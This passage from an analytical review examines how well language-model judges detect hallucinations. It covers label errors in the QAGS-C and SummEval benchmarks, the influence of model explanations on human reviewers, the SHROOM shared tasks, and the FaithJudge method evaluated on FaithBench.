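|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, original labels | 82.0% | 9.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini, revised labels | 83.3% | 1.0% | 90.2% |
| Gemini, original labels | 89.3% | 14.2% | 87.7% |
| Gemini, revised labels | 93.9% | 1.0% | 96.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the reviewers reclassifying false alarms as correct flags. Gemini's false alarms fell from 16 to 1 and GPT-5 Mini's from 11 to 1, though GPT-5 Mini still missed 22 hallucinated summaries. The revised scores therefore depend on whether the reviewers were right to accept so many flags.

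The revised scores for SummEval are less reliable. The researchers estimate 91.0% for GPT-5 Mini and 90.7% for Gemini, assuming the 142 unreviewed cases would turn out like the 100 reviewed ones. But under that assumption, the counts in the first table would give about 95% and 97%. The published gains are closer to what the 100 relabelled cases alone would produce.

### Could the models' reasons have swayed the reviewers?

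The reviewers worked separately at first, but each saw the original label and both models' reasons and quoted words. They agreed in 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases, and discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, the majority of five votes decided the final label, with one vote for each reviewer, one for each model and one for the original label. So whenever both models' answers differed from the original label and the reviewers stayed split, the models' answer prevailed by three votes to two. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

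Other experiments suggest that such influence can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community discussions by theme. The same GPT-4 tags had an F1 of 0.47 against the tags of people working unaided and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Theme tagging is more subjective than checking a summary, and crowd workers may be easier to influence than researchers, so the effect on the news summaries was probably smaller.

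Fact-checking is a closer comparison. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave people difficult claims along with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. People were right 87% of the time when ChatGPT was right and 35% of the time when it was wrong. People without help were right on 49% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong. Showing arguments for both sides reduced this over-reliance on ChatGPT. The reviewers of the news summaries often had opposing arguments too, but not when both models agreed.

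Arguments against an answer may also sway people more than arguments for it. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. A model-written argument against a correct answer lowered its average rating by more than a point, while arguments in favour barely changed the overall average. This could help explain why the reviewers accepted flags more readily than passes, since a flag comes with an argument against the summary.

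They did have some protection, because they had the article and could see from the quoted words what to check. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when they also had sources.

The best check is a blind review, like the one in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024). Nahum and colleagues ran zero-shot prompts on 640 texts from four other datasets in TRUE, the collection that also standardised the QAGS-C and SummEval labels. Two of the researchers then relabelled the disputed texts without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They agreed with the models in 28% to 62% of the disputes, depending on the dataset. The reviewers of the news summaries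 agreed with the two models more often, in 71% and 87% of the cases where both models' answers differed from the label. Nahum and colleagues used older models, including two small ones, so blinding may not fully explain the lower rates.

Even so, they found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong. GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy rose from 73% to 83% on the corrected labels. So faulty labels do make judges look worse than they are, and the higher scores on revised labels aren't just an effect of showing reviewers the models' reasons. The true scores of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini on QAGS-C probably lie between the original and revised figures.

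Both reviews are biased toward higher scores because the reviewers looked only at texts where a model disagreed with the label. If the annotators and the models all missed a hallucination, the models' verdicts still count as correct.

### How much faulty labels can hide

Suppose a judge is right with probability a, a label is wrong with probability e, and the two kinds of error are independent. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

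measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge would score 90%, and a judge that is right 95% of the time would score 86%. Label error rates of this size are realistic. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators with two rounds of training were about 77% accurate individually, and 89% accurate when two of them agreed.

Annotators tend to miss small errors in plausible sentences. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, a widely used dataset, with a refined version. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked nothing. The most common added labels were for generalisations that went further than the source, followed by errors in numbers or logic.

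Other labels are disputable rather than wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, reviewed a selection of 1,749 claims from 14 datasets and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. A judge can reasonably accept one of the ambiguous claims by taking "Red Devils" to mean Manchester United, but an annotator who doesn't know the nickname may reject it. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims, the zero-shot macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Part of that rise came from removing the ambiguous claims, which made the test easier. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their error rates to the full datasets, because they had filtered the claims first.

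On the cleaned set, Seo and colleagues compared the zero-shot prompt with one containing nine worked examples. Eleven of the 12 general-purpose models improved with the examples, including o1, which reached 88.7, and Llama 3.3 70B, which rose from 78.1 to 84.8. They suspect that examples show borderline cases that are hard to cover in an instruction. But their examples also included written reasoning, which may have contributed to the gain.

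### Real conversations without a source

News summaries are a favourable test because the judge can check them against the article. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) tested judges on ordinary chatbot conversations from 2023, where there is usually nothing to check the answer against. Their dataset, AuthenHallu, contains 400 conversations, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers.

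The prompt defines a hallucination as content that conflicts with the user's input, the model's own context or known facts, and the judge may reply only with a label. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 8% | 60% |
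| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 61.7% | 28% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 19% | 65% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 17% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 19% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 16% | 65% |

All six models did better than guessing, but even the best, Qwen-3-32B, missed more than a third of the hallucinations, and more than a third of its flags were wrong. A majority vote among several models didn't beat Qwen-3-32B alone on F1, which suggests that the models often make the same mistakes.

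Ren and colleagues also tried what they call "in-context detection", which adds the first question and answer to the prompt when the judge assesses the second answer. Despite the name, the prompt contains no labelled examples. F1 fell for five of the six models and rose by only 0.4 points for the sixth, Qwen-3-32B. Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 49% to 61%, but its false positive rate went from 19% to 43%. The first answer in each conversation had no earlier turn to include, so these changes come entirely from the second answers, where the effect must have been about twice as large.

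People found the task hard too. On the first half of the conversations, the three annotators had an average F1 of 73.8% when measured against one another, only ten points above Qwen-3-32B's score on the full set. A single annotator labelled the second half.

The definition of hallucination is also unusually wide. When one user asked how to make amphetamines, the chatbot described what amphetamine is instead. The annotators labelled this a hallucination because the answer doesn't address the question, though they didn't call it false in their explanation. About a third of the labelled hallucinations are in this category, conflicts with the user's input. A judge with a narrower definition would miss many of them, however much it knew.

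### Mental-health chatbots

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* reports the worst results, from judges tested on the replies of mental-health chatbots. GPT-4o-mini caught 9.3% of the hallucinations in the paper's own dataset and 1.6% (four of 243) of those in a public one. The stronger models GPT-5 and o3 caught only 15.4% and 7.6%, respectively, in the paper's own dataset.

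The prompt lists six kinds of hallucination, describes a severity scale from 1 to 10 and asks for an explanation, so vagueness does not explain the poor results. The researchers tried several thresholds on that scale, and the reported results for GPT-4o-mini use the lowest, 2.

In one example, a user asked about a treatment for depression, and the chatbot began its reply by introducing itself as a licensed mental health professional. The annotators called this a hallucination, but the judge gave it a severity of 2 and described the reply as mostly accurate. None of the six kinds listed in the prompt clearly covers invented credentials, so the judge may have interpreted the reply correctly but applied a different standard than the annotators.

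People did not apply the standard consistently either. The researchers asked 233 people with different backgrounds to label replies and kept the 55 whose F1 was at least 0.2. Even those 55 averaged only 0.536, and licensed mental-health providers scored lower (0.426) than the general public (0.667).

The researchers replaced the single verdict with narrower questions based on clinical expertise. A model scores the reply in separate prompts for features such as contradictions, invented names, false claims, hedging and professional tone. A conventional classifier, trained on labelled replies, turns the scores into a verdict. This system reached an F1 of 0.717 on the researchers' own dataset and 0.849 on the public one, compared with 0.169 and about 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini as a plain judge.

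Much of that gain on their own dataset seems to come from the training rather than the guidance. A classifier that used only simple text statistics, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.661 without a language model. Another, which combined text statistics with a single hallucination probability from Llama-3.3-70B, scored 0.727, slightly more than the system with clinical questions. Judging from the reported figures, about half the test replies contained hallucinations, so flagging every reply would score 0.67. Only 2% of the original replies contained a hallucination, and at that rate about 93% of the system's flags would be false alarms.

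Rewriting the prompt over 50 rounds with an automatic tool raised F1 only slightly, from 0.400 to 0.453. Labelled examples helped more on the public dataset, where eight raised GPT-5's F1 from 0.230 to 0.516. On the researchers' own data, examples made little difference to the three GPT-4 models they tested.

### Where a plain instruction works

These studies used different texts, models and prompts, so comparing their scores can't isolate any one cause. The best-supported explanation for the differences is whether the judge had a source to check against. HaluEval and FELM each compared judges with and without a source on the same texts, and found that judges usually did better with a relevant passage. But even with a source, zero-shot judges score close to chance on FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen because detectors disagreed about them.

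The lack of a source can't fully explain the mental-health results either. Qwen-3-32B caught 64.5% of the hallucinations in general conversations without a source, while GPT-5, a much stronger model, caught 15.4% in the mental-health replies. Adding eight examples to the prompt more than doubled GPT-5's score on the public dataset. Eight examples can't teach a model much about psychiatry, but they can show what the annotators counted as a hallucination. At least part of the failure is therefore more likely to come from a mismatch of standards than from a lack of clinical knowledge.

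Checking whether people agree is a practical way to spot this problem in advance. If two people who read the same instruction often label the same text differently, the instruction doesn't make clear what counts as a hallucination, and a judge given only that instruction has to guess.

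## Written definitions and machine-labelled examples: the SHROOM task of 2024

In January 2024, a team at the University of Amsterdam gave a language-model judge a written definition of hallucination and solved examples labelled by GPT-4 rather than by people. The judge placed fourth and sixth in the two tracks of an international competition. *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Allen, Polat and Groth, 2024) reports that the team tested the prompt with parts removed three weeks later. Removing the definition clearly hurt performance, but removing the examples raised accuracy.

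### A task with a reference text

Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) describe the SHROOM competition in *SemEval-2024 Task 6*. They collected 4,000 short texts from language systems: 1,500 dictionary-style definitions, 1,500 translations into English and 1,000 paraphrases. Each text came with a reference, such as the correct definition. Five paid annotators judged whether the reference supported all the information in the text, and the majority decided the label.

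One item contains a sentence saying that the Dutch would sometimes inundate the land to hinder the Spanish army. The reference defines "inundate" as "To cover with large amounts of water; to flood", and the system's definition was "To fill with water". The judge can compare the two without outside information, which makes the task easier than checking facts without a source. But it still has to decide whether "fill" goes beyond "cover", and people disagree about such questions. The annotators split three to two on about 30% of the texts.

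Mickus and colleagues therefore scored entries on both accuracy and rank correlation. Each entry had to give the probability that each text was a hallucination. The correlation measures how closely the order of the texts by probability matches their order by the share of annotators who rejected them. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### How GPT-4 supplied the examples

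The Amsterdam prompt first describes what the system was supposed to produce and gives the judge a role, such as lexicographer for definitions. It then defines a hallucination as anything nonsensical or factually incorrect, or any added information that neither the input nor the reference supports. Two solved examples follow, one for each label.

To get the examples, Allen and colleagues drew 64 unlabelled items for each of the three kinds of text. GPT-4 judged each item several times from the instructions alone, with some randomness in its output. If q is the share of "Hallucination" verdicts for an item, its consistency score is the negative entropy of the vote:

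F₀ = q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

A unanimous vote scores 0, the maximum. With five votes and natural logarithms, a four-to-one split scores −0.50 and a three-to-two split −0.67. The first example for each label is the highest-scoring item.

Any further examples should also differ from those already chosen. The method comes from Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting*, who subtract a penalty for similarity:

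F = F₀ − 0.2 × (highest similarity to an example already chosen)

An embedding model measures the similarity by turning each item into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The Amsterdam paper describes the same penalty in words, but its formula uses "1 − similarity" instead of similarity, which would favour near-copies. This is probably a misprint, and it did not affect the competition entry, which used one example per label and so did not need the penalty.

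For the final verdict, GPT-4 answered each prompt 20 times. The share of "Hallucination" answers served as the probability, and the majority answer as the label. Voting reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If each answer about a text has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of five raises that to 68%, but if the chance is only 40%, the vote lowers it to 32%. In Allen and colleagues' tests with GPT-3.5, taking more answers improved both accuracy and rank correlation.

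### The result, and what happened without the examples

The table gives accuracy on the test texts. Entrants in the second track also knew which model had written each text, but the Amsterdam judge did not use that information.

| | Writer unknown | Writer known |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagging anything | 0.593 | 0.633 |
| Organisers' zero-shot prompt, Mistral-7B | 0.697 | 0.745 |
| Amsterdam prompt, GPT-4 | 0.829 | 0.802 |
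| Best entry | 0.847 | 0.813 |

GPT-4 is a much stronger model than Mistral-7B, so the gain over the organisers' prompt doesn't show that the Amsterdam prompt was better. The exact rankings also mean little. With about 1,500 test texts per track, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the sixth entry in the first track was less than one point behind the Amsterdam judge. Mickus and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.721 and 0.656 for the Amsterdam judge. The Amsterdam paper reports 0.652 and 0.605, but these are identical to its GPT-3.5 results on the validation texts, so they are probably a copying error.

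Allen and colleagues ran the follow-up experiment with GPT-3.5, which judged 499 validation texts three times with each version of the prompt. They removed the examples first, then the task description, then the role and finally the definition of hallucination. Accuracy rose when they removed the examples, while rank correlation fell slightly. Removing the task description and the role made hardly any difference, but removing the definition clearly lowered both measures. The paper shows these results only in a chart, so it is hard to tell whether the gain from removing the examples is larger than chance would produce.

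The definition was removed last, so the final step compares a prompt containing the definition with one that has only the question. If the examples had still been there, they might have made up for some of the loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a judge needs to be told the standard, but it does not show that a definition does this better than examples, or how examples would affect a judge without a definition.

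### Where people disagreed

Allen and colleagues also reported the GPT-4 judge's accuracy at each level of annotator agreement. The last column, calculated from the votes, shows how often an average annotator agreed with the majority.

| Annotators' vote | Texts | GPT-4's accuracy | Average annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 145 | 0.621 | 0.600 |
| 4 to 1 | 171 | 0.854 | 0.800 |
| 5 to 0 | 183 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
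| All | 499 | 0.814 | 0.815 |

By this measure, GPT-4 matched the majority as often as a typical annotator did. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. GPT-4 made 55 of its 93 mistakes on texts with a three-to-two vote, where one changed vote would have reversed the label.

Mickus and colleagues point out that the best scores in the competition are what a judge would get by guessing on the split votes and being right about nearly everything else. That works out to about 0.85. The Amsterdam judge instead did better than guessing on the split votes but got 38 of the clearer texts wrong, including 13 on which all five annotators agreed. Disputed labels limit how high any prompt can score on this task, but there was still room to improve on the clear cases.

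### Why the examples may have hurt

One possible explanation is that the judge was shown its own labelling mistakes as correct answers. This could have happened in the competition entry, where GPT-4 both labelled the examples and used them. It can't explain the follow-up experiment, where GPT-3.5 was the judge and the labels came from the stronger GPT-4. Some of those labels may still have been wrong, and even one wrong label could have affected the results a lot, because the experiment used only six examples, one for each of the two labels in each of three kinds of text.

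The selection also favoured easy cases. In one example from the published prompt, the phrase "poop machine" appears in a sentence about a baby sister. The reference definition is an infant, but the system defined the phrase as a person who produces a large amount of poop. GPT-4 labelled that a hallucination, and few people would disagree. The definition to be judged in the same prompt is harder. It gives "weaselly" as resembling or characteristic of a weasel, while the reference gives only resembling a weasel in appearance. The "poop machine" example doesn't help a judge decide whether "characteristic of" adds too much. The worked examples that helped most judges in the previous section may have done so by showing borderline cases, which a method that looks for unanimous votes tends to avoid.

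The examples may also have changed how readily the judge flagged a text, without making it worse at telling hallucinated texts from sound ones. This would fit the lower accuracy and slightly higher rank correlation, because accuracy depends on the cut-off at half the votes, while rank correlation depends only on the order of the texts. If the examples moved all the probabilities up or down, a new cut-off might recover the lost accuracy. Allen and colleagues don't report recall or the false positive rate, so this remains a guess.

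Alternatively, there may have been too few examples. With GPT-3.5, a second example per label raised accuracy, and further ones added little, though rank correlation fell. The paper doesn't report whether two examples per label did better than none.

Machine-labelled examples can work in other settings. Wan and colleagues tested them on 15 classification tasks with Google's PaLM-540B. Average accuracy rose from 68.2% without examples to 73.8% with selected machine-labelled examples, slightly above the 73.3% with human-labelled ones. Four of the tasks involve judging whether one text follows from another, which is close to the SHROOM task, and accuracy on those rose by between 7 and 13 points. Careful selection contributed little, since average accuracy was already 72.5% with examples picked at random from the model's own answers.

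Wan and colleagues also found that examples helped less, and could do harm, when the model was already confident without them. This may have been true of GPT-3.5 with a clear definition, but the Amsterdam experiment can't confirm it because it didn't test human-labelled examples, randomly chosen examples, or GPT-4 without examples. The competition entry might have scored higher without examples.

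### Prompts in the later SHROOM tasks

The organisers have repeated the competition with harder material. Mu-SHROOM, which Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, covered answers to factual questions in 14 languages. Entrants had to mark the exact hallucinated words and find their own evidence. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate 2025 edition on scientific publications. The 2026 edition covered texts about images.

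The main score in Mu-SHROOM is overlap, which is the number of characters that both the judge and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. This measure is harsh because a judge that finds the mistake can still score low. If the annotators mark "silver" and the judge marks "a silver medal", the score is only 6/14, or 0.43.

The rankings are a poor guide to which prompt is best. Vázquez and colleagues generally found no statistically significant differences between entries with neighbouring ranks. In the 2026 edition, the top English entry could plausibly have placed anywhere from first to tenth (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*).

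Some Mu-SHROOM teams filled in a form about their methods, and comparing their submissions is a little more informative. Submissions based on prompting did about as well as the rest on overlap and slightly worse on rank correlation. A submission that used retrieval had a 70% chance of beating a randomly chosen one that did not. However, teams that used retrieval may also have had better models or more time.

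Tests within a single team avoid this problem. The table shows four such tests, all on English texts. Each row compares two versions of one system, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Change to the prompt | Judge | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add retrieved text | GPT-4o-mini | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Optimise instruction and examples | GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Mark words in the text instead of giving their positions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 |
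| Tell the judge to ignore typos | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), the team with the best average rank, reported the first two results in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. Their program proposed new instructions and examples, tested them on texts that people had labelled, and used the scores to guide its next proposals. It thus selected examples for their effect on the result, whereas the Amsterdam method selected them by the model's confidence in them. Overlap rose in nine of the 14 languages, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of about 2.4 points. The program changed the instruction and the examples together, so the gain can't be credited to either alone.

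Other successful teams used examples. AILS-NTUA came first in Czech and Farsi with machine-made examples, and *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) reports first place in Spanish for a few-shot prompt with retrieved text. Neither result shows how well the system would have done without examples.

The other two rows come from Liu and Chen (2025), in *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, and their result on typos shows that adding to a written definition can reduce agreement with annotators. Their judges often marked typos and grammatical errors as hallucinations, which the annotators rarely did. When Liu and Chen told the judge to ignore these errors, its overlap with the annotators fell by 11 points. They suspect that the model couldn't tell such errors from hallucinations, so it also ignored real hallucinations. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and a larger one might have followed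 the instruction better.

They also criticise the definition the annotators received, which partly describes a hallucination as an answer "more specific than it should be". How specific an answer should be is a matter of opinion, so copying this definition into a prompt would pass the same uncertainty to the judge.

Voting became popular in 2025, often with several different judges instead of one judge asked repeatedly. Liu and Chen ran their prompt 12 times, each with a different expert role, and came first in Hindi. In *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), which came first in Arabic and Basque, one model marks the words and three others vote on them. Huang, He and colleagues found that combining five systems raised rank correlation by an average of 5% but generally lowered overlap by about the same amount. A vote is therefore more useful for showing how doubtful a passage is than for deciding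 exactly which words to highlight.

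## Human-labelled examples from the same source: FaithJudge

The Amsterdam team's examples were easy cases labelled by GPT-4. Researchers at the company Vectara, the University of Waterloo and two other universities instead gave their judge other summaries of the same article it was checking against, with the errors marked by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) calls this method FaithJudge. On a deliberately hard test, the best judge's balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%.

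Vectara sells hallucination detection and promotes its own detector, a small trained model called HHEM, so it has a stake in such comparisons. Its website argues that language-model judges may be unreliable, because the precision and recall of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 nearly swapped when Vectara repeated a published test with the same prompt template. The FaithJudge results don't help Vectara promote HHEM, since the open version scored only 52.6% on the hard test when it judged whole summaries. But Vectara also built the test and runs the leaderboard that uses FaithJudge.

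### A test made of disputed summaries

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) built the hard test, *FaithBench*, from summaries of the same passages by ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran five hallucination detectors on the summaries. Two were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo with a prompt, and the others were trained models, including HHEM. The researchers kept passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, then removed garbled texts, which left 75 passages with ten summaries each. Some passages are meant to mislead models. One kind combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession, whom a model may merge into one person.

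Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspicious phrase, explained their reasons and, where possible, linked the phrase to the relevant part of the article. They used three labels:

- "Unwanted" means that the phrase contradicts the article, or that it is neither supported by the article nor true.
- "Benign" means that the article doesn't support the phrase, but common knowledge or logic does, so a reader would accept it.
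- "Questionable" means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

Agreement was sometimes no better than chance when the annotators worked alone. After they discussed their differences, it reached 0.749 for summaries labelled consistent or unwanted, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Including the borderline labels lowered it to between 0.582 and 0.679.

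Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. That produced 396 unwanted, 203 consistent, 84 benign and 67 questionable summaries. Their main results use only the 599 unwanted and consistent ones.

### Three prompts without examples

Before adding examples, Tamber and colleagues compared three zero-shot prompts. The RAGAS prompt makes the judge verify a list of claims that Llama-3.3-70B had extracted from the summary. The other two prompts cover the whole summary. The FACTS Grounding prompt, from a Google leaderboard, requires an answer in JSON, and the 2023 prompt from Luo and colleagues makes the judge reason step by step.

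The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over four datasets: FaithBench, AggreFact (summaries from older systems), RAGTruth, and a set of meeting summaries from TofuEval.

| Judge | RAGAS | FACTS Grounding | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65.4 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
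| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |

No average exceeds 78%, and no prompt is best for every judge. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 7.9 points higher with Luo and colleagues' prompt than with the FACTS prompt, but Llama-3.3-70B scored slightly lower with it. Llama-3.1-8B scored at least nine points higher with the list of claims than with either of the other prompts, though a much larger model wrote the list. An engineer who switches judges should therefore test the wording again.

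FaithBench is a large part of why even the best scores are low. With Luo and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o scored between 80.4% and 85.1% on the other three datasets and 62.5% on FaithBench. Without FaithBench, its average would be 82.4%.

### Nine labelled summaries of the same article

A FaithJudge prompt contains the article, nine summaries of it by other models, and the phrases annotators marked in those summaries, with their labels and the related parts of the article. The judge then decides whether a tenth summary is consistent with the article. Each of the ten summaries is judged this way, and the prompt never includes the label of the summary being judged.

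The next table compares this prompt with the best of the three zero-shot prompts for each judge, on FaithBench only. Choosing the best of three after seeing the scores favours zero-shot prompting, so the comparison, if anything, understates the gain.

| Judge | Best zero-shot prompt | FaithJudge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9 | 71.9 | +14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3 | 73.2 | +8.9 |
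| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | 60.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6 | 77.5 | +10.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 | +13.6 |
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 | 84.0 | +15.2 |

Five of the six judges improved by about nine points or more. Llama-3.1-8B did not improve, and its small size can't be the whole reason, because the slightly smaller Qwen-2.5-7B gained 14 points. The best majority vote of several judges scored 80.7%, below o3-mini-high alone.

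The 84.0% comes from these verdicts by o3-mini-high:

| Annotators' label | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 203 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 84 |

Recall is 322/396, or 81.3%. Specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, is 176/203, or 86.7%. Balanced accuracy is therefore:

(81.3% + 86.7%) / 2 = 84.0%

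Tamber and colleagues don't give such counts for the other prompts and judges, but they report both balanced accuracy and macro-F1. With 396 unwanted and 203 consistent summaries, these two scores narrow down the recall and false positive rate. For o3-mini-high with the best zero-shot prompt, both published scores are possible only if the judge flagged 174 of the unwanted summaries and passed 190 of the consistent ones. The same calculation for two other judges gives the rest of this table.

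| Judge | Recall, zero-shot | Recall, FaithJudge | False positive rate, zero-shot | False positive rate, FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 44% | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | about 37% | 94% | about 5% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 29% | at least 75% | about 7% | over 50% |

All three judges flagged far more summaries once they had the examples. Llama-3.1-8B's balanced accuracy did not change, because its extra false alarms cancelled out its extra correct detections. GPT-4o caught nearly every unwanted hallucination but also wrongly flagged about a third of the sound summaries. Only o3-mini-high combined a large rise in recall with a fairly small rise in false alarms.

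This matters when using the method on ordinary text, where hallucinations are rarer than in FaithBench. Suppose 5% of summaries are hallucinated and the rates in the table stay the same. The method would then lower o3-mini-high's precision only slightly, from 27% to 24%, and nearly double its recall. But it would lower GPT-4o's precision from about 28% to 12%, so seven out of eight alarms would be false. If a busy reviewer had to check every alarm, the extra false alarms would outweigh GPT-4o's 13.6-point gain in balanced accuracy.

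### Why more examples raised recall

Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of annotated summaries in the prompt. As the number grew, recall rose clearly and specificity fell slightly. They explain on their conference poster that the judge flags hallucinations more readily after seeing more mistakes about the same source. Their chart also has a point for ten examples, but it doesn't test detection because the judge sees the annotations for the summary it is judging.

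One way the examples could have this effect is by showing where an article is easy to misread. If four models have merged the two people in a trap passage, the judge can use the annotators' marks to check for the same mistake in the fifth. The more summaries the judge sees, the more likely one of them contains the error in question. The marks would raise recall without causing false alarms, but they would help less with an error that no other model had made. Tamber and colleagues don't report separate results for repeated and new errors.

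The examples also make hallucinations look common. Annotators gave 73% of FaithBench summaries one of the three hallucination labels, so on average between six and seven of the nine examples have such a label. If this biases the judge towards finding errors, the judge will flag doubtful summaries more readily, including some that are sound. This would explain the loss of specificity and the high false positive rates of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B.

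Finally, the examples show how strict the annotators are. The same two or three people appear to have labelled all ten summaries of an article as one batch, so the judge is given their labels for nine summaries before it predicts their label for the tenth. This raises its agreement with the labels, but part of that agreement may reflect personal standards that other readers wouldn't share.

An example on the poster shows that a strict standard can catch small errors but also produce weaker objections. A news story describes an explosion at a plant in Zhangzhou, China, that makes paraxylene, which the story calls "reportedly carcinogenic". Grok-3's summary drops the word "reportedly", which FaithJudge flagged and Tamber and colleagues consider a small but critical error. FaithJudge also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because the plant had only been planned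 for that city. This objection is weaker, since the story says that a public backlash led the government to relocate the factory.

### Where the method can be used

FaithJudge's biggest practical limit is that it needs human-labelled summaries of the document being checked. A company that summarises new documents every day has none, and if people had to annotate several summaries of each document first, they could instead check the one the company wants to use. The method suits cases where the same documents come up repeatedly, such as a leaderboard, where people annotate summaries of a fixed set of articles once and the judge can then assess every new model's summaries of those articles. It might also suit a chatbot that always answers from the same handbook, although Tamber and colleagues didn't test one.

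The method seems to work well for the leaderboard. Ten models form 45 pairs, and FaithJudge ordered six of those pairs differently from the human annotations when all three hallucination labels counted. The older leaderboard, based on HHEM, ordered 16 differently.

The 84.0% also leaves out the 151 benign and questionable summaries, a fifth of FaithBench. The judge flagged 40% of the benign ones and 57% of the questionable ones. When Tamber and colleagues asked it to use "benign" as a separate verdict, it correctly labelled only ten of the 84 benign summaries, even though its examples included that label. Excluding these cases makes the score easier to interpret, because annotators disagree about them too, but a judge in real use will have to handle them.

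When the test includes them and counts them as hallucinated, o3-mini-high scores 77.6% with FaithJudge and 65.2% with the FACTS prompt. The gain is still large, at 12.4 points instead of 15.2.

The choice of articles probably inflated the gain as well. Bao and colleagues looked for articles on which existing detectors disagreed, and one of those detectors was GPT-4o with a zero-shot prompt. When detectors disagree, some must be wrong, so they ended up with articles on which zero-shot prompts do badly. They did not use any FaithJudge prompt to select the articles.

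RAGTruth better indicates the gain on more typical material. It has responses from six models, so the judge sees up to five other annotated responses to the same source. The table gives o3-mini-high's balanced accuracy in percent.

| RAGTruth task | FACTS Grounding, zero-shot | FaithJudge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 80.3 | 84.9 | +4.6 |
| Answers to questions | 81.6 | 85.4 | +3.8 |
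| Descriptions of businesses from data | 75.1 | 85.1 | +10.0 |

The examples helped on all three tasks, but the gain for summaries was less than a third of the gain in the main FaithBench comparison. The two comparisons also used different numbers of examples, so the selection of articles may not explain the whole gap. Tamber and colleagues removed every RAGTruth source for which none of the responses contained a hallucination, so the remaining sources are not a random sample of ordinary text.

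None of these experiments measures how much it matters that the examples come from the same article as the summary being judged. Measuring that would require giving the same judge nine human-labelled summaries of other articles, which would show the annotators' standard but not the errors that summaries of this article tend to contain.

### Examples from other items

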